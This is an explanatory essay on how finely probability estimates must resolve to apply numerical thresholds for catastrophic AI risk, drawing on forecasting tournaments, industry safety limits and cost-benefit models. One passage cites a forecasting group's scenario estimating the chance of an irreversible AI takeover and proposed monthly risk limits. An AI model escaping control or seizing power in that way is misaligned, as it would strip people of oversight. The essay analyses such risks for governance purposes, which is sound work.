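# How fine-grained probability estimates must be to set thresholds for catastrophic AI risk

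## Risk thresholds, small probabilities and resolution: the basic terms

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability of a harm, above which a company or state must not go ahead with the activity that might cause it. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades, and some researchers want developers and regulators to adopt them for artificial intelligence (AI). The harms at issue include catastrophes that could kill a large part of humanity. The tolerable probability of such a catastrophe may be far below 1%, and there is no long run of past cases to count, so estimates have to come from modelling and the judgement of experts and forecasters. The threshold is usable only if those estimates are precise enough to separate a tolerable probability from an intolerable one.

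Suppose a regulator forbids the release of any AI system with more than a 0.0001% chance, or one in a million, of causing human extinction. A panel of forecasters estimates the chance for a new system at 0.000001%, so the system passes. On another day, the same panel might just as easily have answered 0.001%, and the system would have failed. The two answers differ by a factor of 1,000. With eight billion people alive, they correspond to 80 and 80,000 expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die). If the panel cannot tell these probabilities apart, the regulator cannot apply the limit.

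Morris (2023) used the same two numbers to raise this problem in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments. Some advocates of precaution hold that if forecasters cannot distinguish the two numbers, we should treat the smaller as if it were the larger. FRI planned to test by experiment whether forecasters can distinguish them.

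### Thresholds on risk and thresholds on capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a proposal for the most advanced general-purpose systems, defines risk thresholds by the likelihood and severity of a harm. A hypothetical threshold might prohibit a developer from releasing a system if the probability that it causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths within twelve months of release is above 1 in 100,000.

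The number in such a rule means little without the time period and the hazards it covers. The same number allows more risk per year than per decade, and a limit that covers only biological attacks should be lower than one that covers every route to 1,000 deaths. The US launch industry once worked with a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), then moved to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The figure in the rule more than tripled, but the total permitted risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million.

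Risk limits in other industries can be very low. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites examples from aviation and nuclear power. Under a US aviation rule, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

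AI developers mostly use something else. A capability threshold is a limit stated in terms of what a system can do. Again an invented example: a developer must add safeguards before release if people without laboratory training, working with the system, complete more than half the steps of a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. There is no probability of harm anywhere in that rule. Testers can run the trial and count the steps, which is the attraction. The drawback is that capability is only a proxy. How much harm follows also depends on how many people want to do harm, whether they can get access to the system, and how well society has prepared. (The vocabulary is not settled. OpenAI's safety framework of 2023 used the name "risk thresholds" for limits that were, on the definitions given here, capability thresholds.)

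Using capability thresholds mostly shifts the problem of tiny probabilities to the choice of threshold. Somebody has to justify drawing the line at half the steps rather than a quarter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends fixing a tolerable level of risk, modeling how the capability could lead to harm, and setting the capability threshold where the estimated risk would cross that level. The last step requires estimating a small probability, but a developer can skip it. According to the same paper, companies in 2024 seemed to ask mainly whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that was. A threshold set that way may be sensible, but nobody knows how strict it is.

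### Total risk and added risk

A limit can also be absolute, applying to the total risk of some harm, or marginal, applying to the risk that one system adds to a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of AI companies' policies, notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. Limiting marginal risk also seems fairer for harms that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, since a developer did not cause the attacks that would have happened anyway. The limit still has to be set as an amount of added harm or probability rather than a percentage of the baseline, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks.

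The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Developers variously compare a new model with what people can do without AI, with the world in some earlier year, with their own previous model, or with a competitor's. Suppose a rule lets each new system add at most 0.01 percentage points to the yearly probability of some catastrophe, measured against the systems already on the market. If ten successive systems each add 0.009 points, all ten pass, but the total rises by 0.09 points, nine times what the rule appeared to allow. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic. A baseline fixed at a date before modern AI would reveal the cumulative increase, but *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found that the policies do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use.

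Limits on marginal risk can also require finer estimates. Suppose a release raises the total risk from 0.10% to 0.11%. Analysts who estimate both totals and subtract must detect a difference of only a tenth of the original risk. They can try to estimate the increase directly, for instance by modelling the extra attacks that the system makes possible, but they then have to estimate a very small probability, 0.01 percentage points, which is difficult in itself.

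### Catastrophe and extinction

The standard definitions in this area come from forecasting tournaments, especially FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people picked for their top accuracy in earlier tournaments. In the XPT, a catastrophe is an event in which more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means that the human population falls below 5,000.

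With eight billion people alive, the threshold for catastrophe is 800 million deaths, which could leave more than seven billion survivors. Extinction requires the death of 99.99994% of humanity. Vasco Grilo, in a comment on Morris's post, guessed that many forecasters who answer the extinction question are really thinking of losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 80 million and 800,000 people alive. If he is right, some published extinction estimates are for a less severe event and are too high for the one FRI asked about.

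Other sources use different cutoffs. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, defines catastrophe in nearly the same way but counts the loss of 95% of the population within 25 years as "near or complete" extinction. Estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same severity and period.

Hadshar, writing with FRI, reported the XPT's median forecasts for AI. Superforecasters put catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100, and extinction at 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. AI experts put catastrophe at 0.35% by 2030 and 12% by 2100, and extinction at 0.02% by 2030 and 3% by 2100. The two groups' medians for extinction by 2030 differ by a factor of 200, so a limit set between them would be exceeded on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. These forecasts cover the total risk from AI up to each date, so a threshold for a single system would require asking a different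 question.

### What a probability means when the event can happen only once

Metaculus explains an 18% chance of a global catastrophe this century as meaning that, of 1,000 runs of the century, about 180 would contain one. These runs are imaginary, since nobody can rerun the century. The percentage measures the forecaster's confidence. She is as confident that a catastrophe will happen as she would be of drawing a black ball from an urn with 180 black balls among 1,000.

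A forecaster's probabilities must still be coherent, meaning that they follow the rules of probability. For example, she cannot give extinction by 2100 a lower probability than extinction by 2030, or extinction from AI a higher probability than extinction from all causes. But coherence leaves a lot of room when probabilities are this small. The superforecasters' median risks of extinction by 2030 from AI, nuclear war and natural causes other than disease add up to 0.0015%, while their median for extinction from any cause was 0.01%, nearly seven times as much. These figures do not contradict each other, because the sum leaves out pandemics and unnamed causes, and the medians of a group need not add up anyway.

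The other check is the forecaster's record on settled questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored XPT participants on 38 such questions and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Such a record is evidence of general skill, but it is much harder to learn whether that skill extends to forecasting extinction, because feedback on those forecasts is slow (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*).

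### Orders of magnitude, odds and the log scale

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Very small probabilities are easier to compare in orders of magnitude than in percentages, where differences are hard to see among strings of zeros. Two common ways to show these differences are to write the probability as odds of the form "1 in 10,000" and to use a log scale, on which equal steps are equal ratios. Strictly, odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so 10% is 1 to 9, but for small probabilities the difference is negligible.

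| Percentage | Odds | Position on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 | −1 (10⁻¹) |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | −2 (10⁻²) |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | −3 (10⁻³) |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | −4 (10⁻⁴) |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 (10⁻⁶) |

The position is the exponent when one writes the probability as a power of ten. Each of the first three moves down the table is one step, and the last, from 0.01% to 0.0001%, is two. On an ordinary one-metre ruler running from 0 to 100%, by contrast, 1% lies a centimetre from zero, 0.01% a tenth of a millimetre, and 0.0001% a thousandth of a millimetre. Someone marking that ruler by hand would put the last two in the same place, although one risk is a hundred times the other.

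The log scale cannot represent zero, because repeatedly dividing a positive number by ten never reaches it, but some forecasters do answer zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion*, an analysis of the tournament's data, found that 7 of 163 forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly 0, and excluded such answers from its averages as nonsensical.

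### Calibration, discrimination and resolution

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events to which she gives a 10% chance occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have either without the other. One who gives a 10% chance of rain every morning, in a place where it rains one day in ten, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Another who ranks every risk in the right order but makes each probability ten times too high has good discrimination and poor calibration.

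The second forecaster is more useful for deciding which risk to work on first. But a threshold compares an estimate with a fixed number, so ranking the risks correctly is not enough. If the limit is 1%, she will report a risk of 0.2% as 2% and stop a system that should have passed.

Resolution is the smallest ratio between two probabilities that a method can reliably tell apart. A method with a resolution of ten can separate 0.1% from 1% but not 0.1% from 0.3%. Statisticians also use the word for one component of a forecaster's score, a meaning closer to discrimination. Resolution can vary along the probability scale. A panel that easily distinguishes 10% from 20% may be unable to distinguish 0.001% from 0.01%, even though the ratio between the second pair is much larger.

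Good calibration on larger probabilities is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on very small ones. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance to each of 200 unrelated events, of which 20 happen. That is good evidence that she is calibrated at 10%, because only about two would have happened if the true chance were 1%. She might also give a 0.01% chance to each of 200 other events, none of which happen. The chance of seeing none is 98% if her estimate is exactly right, 82% if the true probability is 0.1%, ten times her estimate, and over 99.9% if it is 0.0001%. These results barely test her calibration at 0.01%, since seeing none was likely in all three cases.

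## Working out how fine the estimate must be

To apply a limit, a regulator only needs to know whether the risk is above or below it, so the precision required depends on how far the estimate lies from the limit. A forecaster who cannot tell a 0.01% risk from a 0.1% risk is precise enough for a limit of 5%, because both figures fall far below it, but not for a limit of 0.03%, which lies between them.

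### The undecided range

Let T be the limit and k the estimate's error factor, so that the 90% range runs from the estimate divided by k to the estimate multiplied by k. If the estimate is below T/k, the whole range lies under the limit and the regulator can approve. If it is above T × k, the whole range lies over the limit and the regulator can refuse. If it is between those values, the range includes the limit and the case is undecided.

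If the limit is 0.1% and the error factor is 10, the regulator approves estimates below 0.01%, refuses those above 1%, and cannot decide in between. An estimate of 0.3% is undecided because its range runs from 0.03% to 3%. With an error factor of 2, the undecided range shrinks to between 0.05% and 0.2%, so the regulator refuses at 0.3%. If estimates were spread evenly on a log scale from 0.0001% to 100%, a third would be undecided with an error factor of 10 and a tenth with a factor of 2.

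The rule also shows how precise an estimate must be in a particular case. Dividing the larger of the estimate and the limit by the smaller gives the number that the error factor must stay below. If the limit is 0.1%, an estimate of 0.0001% can have an error factor of almost 1,000. An estimate of 0.08% needs an error factor below 1.25, which is probably unachievable for a catastrophe that has never happened.

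The 90% range leaves a 5% chance on each side, so a system approved with an estimate of exactly T/k still has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the limit. A regulator who finds that too high must use a wider range and accept more undecided cases. The rule also depends on k, which forecasters can misjudge. If they claim an error factor of 2 when it is really 10, the regulator will approve systems that belong in the undecided range.

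Setting several limits makes imprecise estimates a bigger problem. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, proposes sorting AI systems by expected harm into tiers, each with its own safeguards, and notes that assessors must measure risk precisely enough to place a system in a tier. Each boundary between tiers has its own undecided range, so an assessor with an error factor of k can place a system confidently in a middle tier only if the top of the tier is more than k² times the bottom. For an error factor of 10, that is more than a hundred times. The memo gives an example in which a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. With a single cutoff at 2.2%, midway between them on a log scale, the assessor can classify both correctly only if the error factor is below about 2.2.

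### Limits from other industries

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes three ways regulators choose a limit. They can look at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. They can copy another industry's limit, which seems to be what most do. Or they can weigh costs against benefits.

The best-known figures to copy are aviation's one in a billion per flight-hour and the British nuclear limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant-year for the death of a member of the public. Between the two nuclear figures, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The top of this middle band is exactly 100 times the bottom, so nobody could confidently place a plant inside it using an estimate with an error factor of 10. This matters less than it might seem to, because an operator unsure whether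 a plant belongs in the middle band or below it can make the reductions anyway.

US nuclear regulators use their numerical safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements. One goal covers the risk to individuals within a mile of a plant, and another covers the risk to the population within 50 miles. Regulators can use an estimate this way to inform a rule without using it to decide whether any single plant may operate.

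Many regulators use the same limit for the death of one person, 1 in a million per year, but there is no such agreement for accidents that kill many people at once. A survey by Ehrhart and colleagues, which the same paper reports, found acceptable yearly probabilities for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The looser figure comes from British limits on transporting dangerous substances, under which 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable. The stricter one comes from Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, under which 1 in a billion is unacceptable. The two countries' acceptable and unacceptable levels each differ by a factor of 100,000, so for a regulator who wants to copy a limit, the choice of country matters far more than whether the forecaster is good or mediocre.

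Extrapolating a formula from smaller accidents doesn't help much either. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident killing 10 × N people is a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 divided by N², which gives 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. The square reflects a special aversion to large accidents. Extended to the XPT's cutoff for a catastrophe, 800 million deaths, the formula gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²¹ a year. The formula was presumably never meant for such a case, and no known method could show that an AI system meets that limit.

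People also disagree about whether these limits suit AI. Engineers can support aviation's figure with models and test data. At a workshop of the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute, summarised in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, participants objected that AI systems are new, constantly changing and usable for almost anything, with little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people started to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair argument for choosing a number early, but it does not show that anyone can yet estimate an AI system's risk well enough to compare it with that number.

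### Limits from benefit and loss

Suppose a release would bring a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L if it causes a catastrophe. The release is worth the risk if the probability of catastrophe times L is less than B, so the probability must be below B/L. If the loss would be 1,000 times the benefit, the limit is 0.1%. (If a catastrophe also wipes out the benefit, the exact limit is B/(B + L), which is almost the same when L is much larger than B.) CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a study of the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, reports that government agencies there commonly weigh a technology's advantages against its risk of harm when they define acceptable risk.

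A limit derived this way is also an estimate, with its own error factor. If the estimates of the risk and the limit each have an error factor of 10, and their errors are independent and roughly log-normal (bell-shaped on a log scale), the combined error factor is about 26. The undecided range then runs from 1/26 of the limit to 26 times the limit.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies the method to human extinction. In his model, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The highest acceptable risk is the welfare gained from AI divided by total welfare with AI. This limit depends on risk aversion, which in the model determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The limit is 35% with low risk aversion, 4.9% with a moderate value, and 1.9% with a higher one.

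If AI also halves the death rate, these limits rise steeply, to 57%, 29% and 26.5%. People who are already rich gain little from more consumption, but longer lives do not lose their value in the same way, and the model measures them in the same units as the lives lost to extinction. However, Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would disagree, and adopting their view would lower the limits.

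A simpler version of the model, in which AI carries a constant yearly risk of extinction for as long as people use it, shows how much precision a decision can demand. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption per person, so 10% growth justifies a yearly risk of at most 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7%. Jones tries two yearly risks, 1% and 2%, which he says are made up. At 1%, with low risk aversion, society should run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one in three chance of extinction. At 2%, it should stop immediately. A regulator would need an estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.7 to approve the AI at 1%, and to within a factor of 1.2 to refuse it at 2%.

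A risk that falls below the limit can still be worth paying a lot to remove. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner should be willing to give up at least 10% of all consumption every year to remove even a risk of about 1%. A 1% risk would pass all of the one-time limits above, but an activity can be worth its risk and still be worth making much safer. A regulator who only compares estimates with a limit therefore misses most of what the estimates could be used for.

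### Numbers proposed for AI

Few people have proposed numerical thresholds for AI risk. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says risk thresholds have the most direct link to societal impact but are hard to implement. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone, but it remained unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

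The most specific proposal is in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It suggests, as an example, requiring each company to incur less than 1% existential risk per month. The risk would be a weighted average of estimates by independent assessors with an employee's access to the company. The group supposes that, at full speed, going from systems that fully automate coding to systems that outperform top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It guesses that regulation could reduce this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies each incurring 1% a month would reach a combined risk of 40% in 17 months. The 1% figure comes neither from another industry nor from a comparison of costs and benefits.

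This limit reflects what the group thinks is achievable, and the group itself calls the number "enormously high". It is also hard to enforce. With an error factor of 10, the assessors could not confidently approve or refuse a company whose estimated risk of takeover was between 0.1% and 10% a month. Over 18 months, that range adds up to a chance of takeover between 1.8% and 85%.

| Limit | Undecided with k = 2 | Undecided with k = 10 |
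|---|---|---|
| 4.9%, once (extinction, moderate risk aversion) | 2.5% to 9.8% | 0.49% to 49% |
| 1% per company per month (existential risk) | 0.5% to 2% | 0.1% to 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 a year (1,000 deaths, British transport) | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion a year (1,000 deaths, Swiss tunnels) | 1 in 2 billion to 1 in 500 million | 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100 million |

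Imprecision also causes delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that must keep its monthly risk under a ceiling close to 1% while reaching each level of capability at most a year late. In its scenario, built on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the final system would pose a risk about 57 times the ceiling without further safety research. An estimate with an error factor of 10 is precise enough to justify refusing that system. Bringing the risk down to the ceiling means halving it 5.8 times, which takes at least 17 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety research.

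But a regulator who follows the undecided-range rule will not approve a system whose estimated risk is at the ceiling. With an error factor of 10, the company has to reduce the estimated risk to a tenth of the ceiling, which takes 3.3 more halvings and almost ten more months. With an error factor of 2, it needs one more halving, which takes about three months. Gan's scenario allows 30 months for all development, so with the coarser estimate the company would use about 27 of them before it put any computing power into making the system more capable. These times are illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces risk. But if they are roughly right, developers have a strong reason to pay for better estimates.

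### Changing the period and splitting the budget

Limits must be in the same units to be compared. A limit of 1% per century is about 0.01% per year. If developers release 20 systems a year and each gets an equal share of that yearly limit, the limit per release is 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000.

Simple division works only for small probabilities. If p is the risk in one period, the risk over n periods is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A limit of 1% a month comes to 11.4% a year for one company and 30% for three, where multiplication would give 12% and 36%. Mismatched units can also exaggerate a contrast. The AI Futures Project compares its limit of 1 in 100 per month with aviation's 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Ignoring the units gives a ratio of ten million. With both limits expressed per hour, the ratio is about 14,000, which is still startling because the AI event would be much worse.

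Splitting a limit does not change the error factor needed, as long as the risk is split in the same way. A release carrying a tenth of its permitted risk is a factor of ten below the limit whether that limit is 1% or 0.0005%. But splitting forces forecasters to work with much smaller probabilities, where their records give almost no evidence of their accuracy. It also creates more chances to go wrong. If a regulator approves 20 releases a year, each with estimated risk right at T/k, on average one of them will exceed its share.

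The budget can also be split unequally. A minor update presumably needs a smaller share than a system with new abilities, though someone then has to decide how much smaller. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the combined risk from all companies, while most discussion concerns one company's procedures at a time. Unless someone tracks the total, the overall risk can keep growing as new companies enter, even if every company stays within its own limit.

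A threshold that covers only a short period can miss some risks entirely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that twelve months would fit the business cycle, but notes that developing a biological weapon may take several years. If a rule counts only harm within a year of a model's release, it leaves out an attack in the third year, however carefully anyone estimates the yearly risk.

### Why added risk is harder to estimate

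When analysts subtract one total risk from another to get a marginal risk, the result is much smaller than either total but carries the errors of both. Suppose they put the yearly risk of some attack at 1.0% without a new AI system and 1.1% with it, each with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.1 points has a standard error of 0.42 points, more than four times the difference itself. The analysts could not tell whether the system raises or lowers the risk.

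The errors in the two totals are rarely independent. Analysts who overestimate the number of would-be attackers will do so in both totals, and much of that error cancels in the difference. But even if the two errors have a correlation of 0.99, the difference has a standard error of 0.04 points, which is small enough to distinguish 0.1 from zero but not from 0.12. Estimating the extra attacks directly avoids this problem because analysts then don't need to know the total very accurately.

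### When a coarse estimate is enough

Coarse estimates suffice when every plausible value lies on the same side of the limit. The XPT's superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and its AI experts gave 3%. Whether this eightfold disagreement matters depends on the limit. Both figures are below 4.9%, Jones's limit for moderate risk aversion, but his stricter limit of 1.9% falls between them. (The comparison is rough, since his limits apply to a single decision and the forecasts to everything that happens until 2100.)

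The safety limits of other industries lead to different conclusions again. Extinction would kill everyone, so a yearly probability of extinction adds at least that much to each person's yearly risk of death. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' median is about 0.005% a year and the experts' about 0.04%. These are about 50 and 390 times the common limit of 1 in a million. On the British nuclear figures, the superforecasters' estimate falls in the middle band and the experts' in the unacceptable one. Someone who applies the limit of 1 in a million and someone who applies 4.9% will therefore disagree about AI whichever group of forecasters they trust, and finer estimates would not resolve their disagreement.

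The other favourable case is when a mistake near the limit does little harm. If the limit T is the benefit B divided by the loss, the expected gain from approving a system with true risk p is B × (1 − p/T). At the limit this is zero, so approving and refusing are equally good. If the true risk is 1.2 times the limit, approving the system brings an expected loss of only 0.2B. Far from the limit, wrongly approving a system can be much worse than wrongly refusing one. Refusing a system whose risk is a tenth of the limit forgoes an expected gain of 0.9B, while approving one whose risk is ten times the limit brings an expected loss of 9B.

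This inequality supports leaning towards refusal inside the undecided range. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise recommends a margin of safety that grows with how severe and irreversible the harm would be. Extinction is permanent, whereas a regulator can usually reconsider a refusal once the system is safer or the estimate is better, though the delay has drawbacks.

A regulator who weighs costs and benefits can always reach a decision by averaging over her uncertainty about the risk and comparing the average with the limit. The precision of the estimate still matters, because wide uncertainty can raise the average well above her best guess, the median. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, her median estimate is 0.05%, and her uncertainty is log-normal. With an error factor of 10, the average is about 2.7 times the median, or about 0.13%, so she should refuse even though her best guess is half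 the limit. With an error factor of 2, the average is only 0.055%, so she should approve.

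## Choosing the scale: words, equal bins, percentages or powers of ten

A scale that is too coarse can keep forecasters from conveying all they know. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30%, but their written report to President Kennedy described this as "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote it meant the phrase to sound unpromising, but Kennedy read it as favourable.

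*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tells this story before measuring how much accuracy forecasters lose when a coarser scale replaces their percentages.

### What rounding costs

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. 1,832 people made 888,328 percentage forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers imitated coarser scales by dividing 0 to 100% into bins and moving every forecast to the midpoint of its bin. With three equal bins, for example, a forecast of 95% becomes 83.3%.

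Each number of bins corresponds to a way intelligence analysts express uncertainty. Two bins represent phrases like "we judge", from which a reader learns little more than that something is probably true. Three represent low, moderate and high confidence, and seven represent verbal categories from "remote" to "almost certain". The researchers compared the forecasts' Brier scores before and after rounding. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better.

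The table gives the mean increase in the Brier score per question, with the median in brackets.

| Scale | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 equal bins | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
| 3 equal bins | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| 7 equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| 7 unequal bins (US intelligence scale, 2015) | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Superforecasters lost the most because their forecasts contained the most information, but the means exaggerate the loss. A 1% forecast for an event that does not happen scores 0.0001. Moving that forecast to 7.1%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins, raises the score to 0.0051, which is 51 times as high but still very good. A few questions like this can dominate an average of percentage changes, so the medians are a better guide.

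The last two rows matter most for thresholds. They show that the placement of a scale's boundaries can matter more than the number of categories. Both scales have seven categories, but the 2015 scale has narrower ones at the ends, with the lowest covering 1% to 5%. That change alone cut the superforecasters' mean loss from 40% to 6%.

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many equal bins each person could use, defined as the smallest number at which rounding no longer caused a statistically detectable loss in the median score. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins. Among forecasters in general, those with an hour of probability training could use about 0.7 more bins than similar people without it. Education and numeracy made no detectable difference.

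The 11.3 figure is probably an underestimate of how finely superforecasters can divide the scale, at least for the kinds of question they answered. The test finds more usable bins for people who answer more questions, simply because it has more data on them. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their statistical choices as deliberately conservative. The test can also miss small losses from rounding. Someone torn between 10% and 15% may sensibly answer 12%, and rounding that to the nearest 10% loses information even if the effect on accuracy is too small to detect. A forecaster's error presumably shrinks gradually with skill, rather than depending on a fixed number of probabilities they can hold in mind.

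### What happens inside the lowest bin

Eleven equal bins are each about nine percentage points wide, so 0.01% and 5% fall in the same bin, although 5% is 500 times as large. Separating 0.01% from 0.1% would take about 1,000 equal bins. If superforecasters could distinguish only eleven equal bins, their estimates could not show whether a risk was above or below most of the limits that regulators use in other industries.

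The same data show that they can do better than that. When the researchers rounded only the superforecasters' forecasts between 0 and 14%, the mean Brier score got 85.8% worse and the median 32.2% worse. Around 50%, the mean loss was only 1.8%. (The results for forecasts between 86% and 100% are identical, because a 3% chance that something happens is a 97% chance that it does not.)

Some of that loss could occur even if superforecasters could not tell small probabilities apart. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to every unlikely event, and 1% of them happen. Moving all her forecasts to 7.1% makes her expected score 38% worse. To address this, the researchers also rounded forecasts to the average in each bin instead of the midpoint, and their findings held up. Superforecasters can therefore probably distinguish between probabilities below 14%.

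It is unknown whether this ability stops at telling 1% from 10% or extends as far as telling 0.01% from 0.1%. About 19% of all the forecasts were exactly 0 or 100%, and a forecaster who answers 0 might believe anything from 0.4% to one in a billion. The researchers checked their results with the log score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened), which gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0 for an event that happens. They therefore had to replace 0 with 1% and 100% with 99%, which erased any difference between a forecast of 0 and one of 1%.

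The questions also had much shorter horizons than questions about AI catastrophe. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. A forecast made in 2022 about extinction by 2100 has a horizon about 370 times as long. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for the shorter and longer horizons in their data, but the tournament had no questions that would take decades to settle.

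Forecasters as a whole did not show the same skill at the bottom of the scale. Rounding their forecasts of 0 to 14% made the mean Brier score 3.4% worse but the median 0.5% better. On the log score, both the mean and the median improved. Many of these forecasters were too confident and would have scored better on a typical question by forecasting 7%. A regulator should therefore want evidence that a particular panel's small probabilities are informative before preserving every decimal place.

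### Adding noise instead of rounding

Rounding treats a step of one percentage point as the same size everywhere. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a post about simulated forecasts, explains that this is misleading because moving a forecast from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds by 1.2, while moving it from 94.5% to 99.5% multiplies them by almost 12, a much larger change in confidence. On a scale of log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), steps of equal size multiply the odds by the same factor. For small probabilities, this scale is almost the same as an ordinary log scale.

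Rounding is also a flawed test because it can improve a forecast by accident, for instance by moving 75% up to 77% for an event that happens. To avoid this, niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, adds random noise, drawn uniformly between −σ/2 and +σ/2, to the log odds of each forecast, then converts the results back to probabilities and scores them. niplav increases the width σ until the average log score has fallen by 0.01, and reports that width as the precision of the forecasts. A smaller width is supposed to mean greater precision.

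The widths were 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's surveys, 1.28 for its prediction markets, 1.32 for PredictionBook and 1.19 for Metaculus. niplav calls the unit a bit, which would mean a doubling of the odds. But the post's worked example, in which 75% rounds to 77%, is correct only with natural logarithms, where one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. On that basis, the noise multiplied or divided the odds by up to 2.1 in the surveys, 1.9 in the markets and on PredictionBook, and 1.8 on Metaculus.

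Thresholds would be much easier to set if forecasters could distinguish catastrophe probabilities that differ by a factor of two, but niplav's figures are not evidence that they can, even for everyday probabilities. Let x be the natural log odds of a forecast. The log score is x − ln(1 + eˣ) if the event happens and −ln(1 + eˣ) if it does not. Symmetric noise in x leaves its average unchanged, so the expected loss comes entirely from the ln(1 + eˣ) term. That term is the same in both cases, so the expected loss does not depend on whether the event happened.

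Two of niplav's own test sets contain the same forecasts (40%, 65%, 80% and 90%) but opposite outcomes, so one forecaster did fairly well and the other did terribly. The measure must give both sets the same precision, apart from random variation in the noise, because it reflects how close the forecasts are to 50%. Metaculus gets a better figure than the surveys because its forecasts are less extreme, so the figure is no evidence that its users can make finer distinctions.

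The measure also barely penalizes large amounts of noise in the tail. The next table shows how much noise it takes to lower the average log score by 0.01 if every forecast is the same.

| Every forecast | Largest factor by which noise multiplies or divides the odds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 1,500 |

In the last row, noise can turn a forecast of 0.01% into anything from 1 in 15 million to 13% before the measure registers a loss. That would matter to a regulator with a limit of 0.1%, because noise could move a forecast from below the limit to far above it. Testing whether a forecaster can tell 1% from 2% requires comparing how often the events given each forecast happened.

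### Official scales and their lowest categories

For a threshold on catastrophic risk, the most important part of a scale is the bottom. Official scales differ a lot there.

| Scale | Lowest category |
|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Council, seven equal bins | 0 to 14% |
| US Director of National Intelligence, 2015 | 1% to 5% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 0 to 1% |
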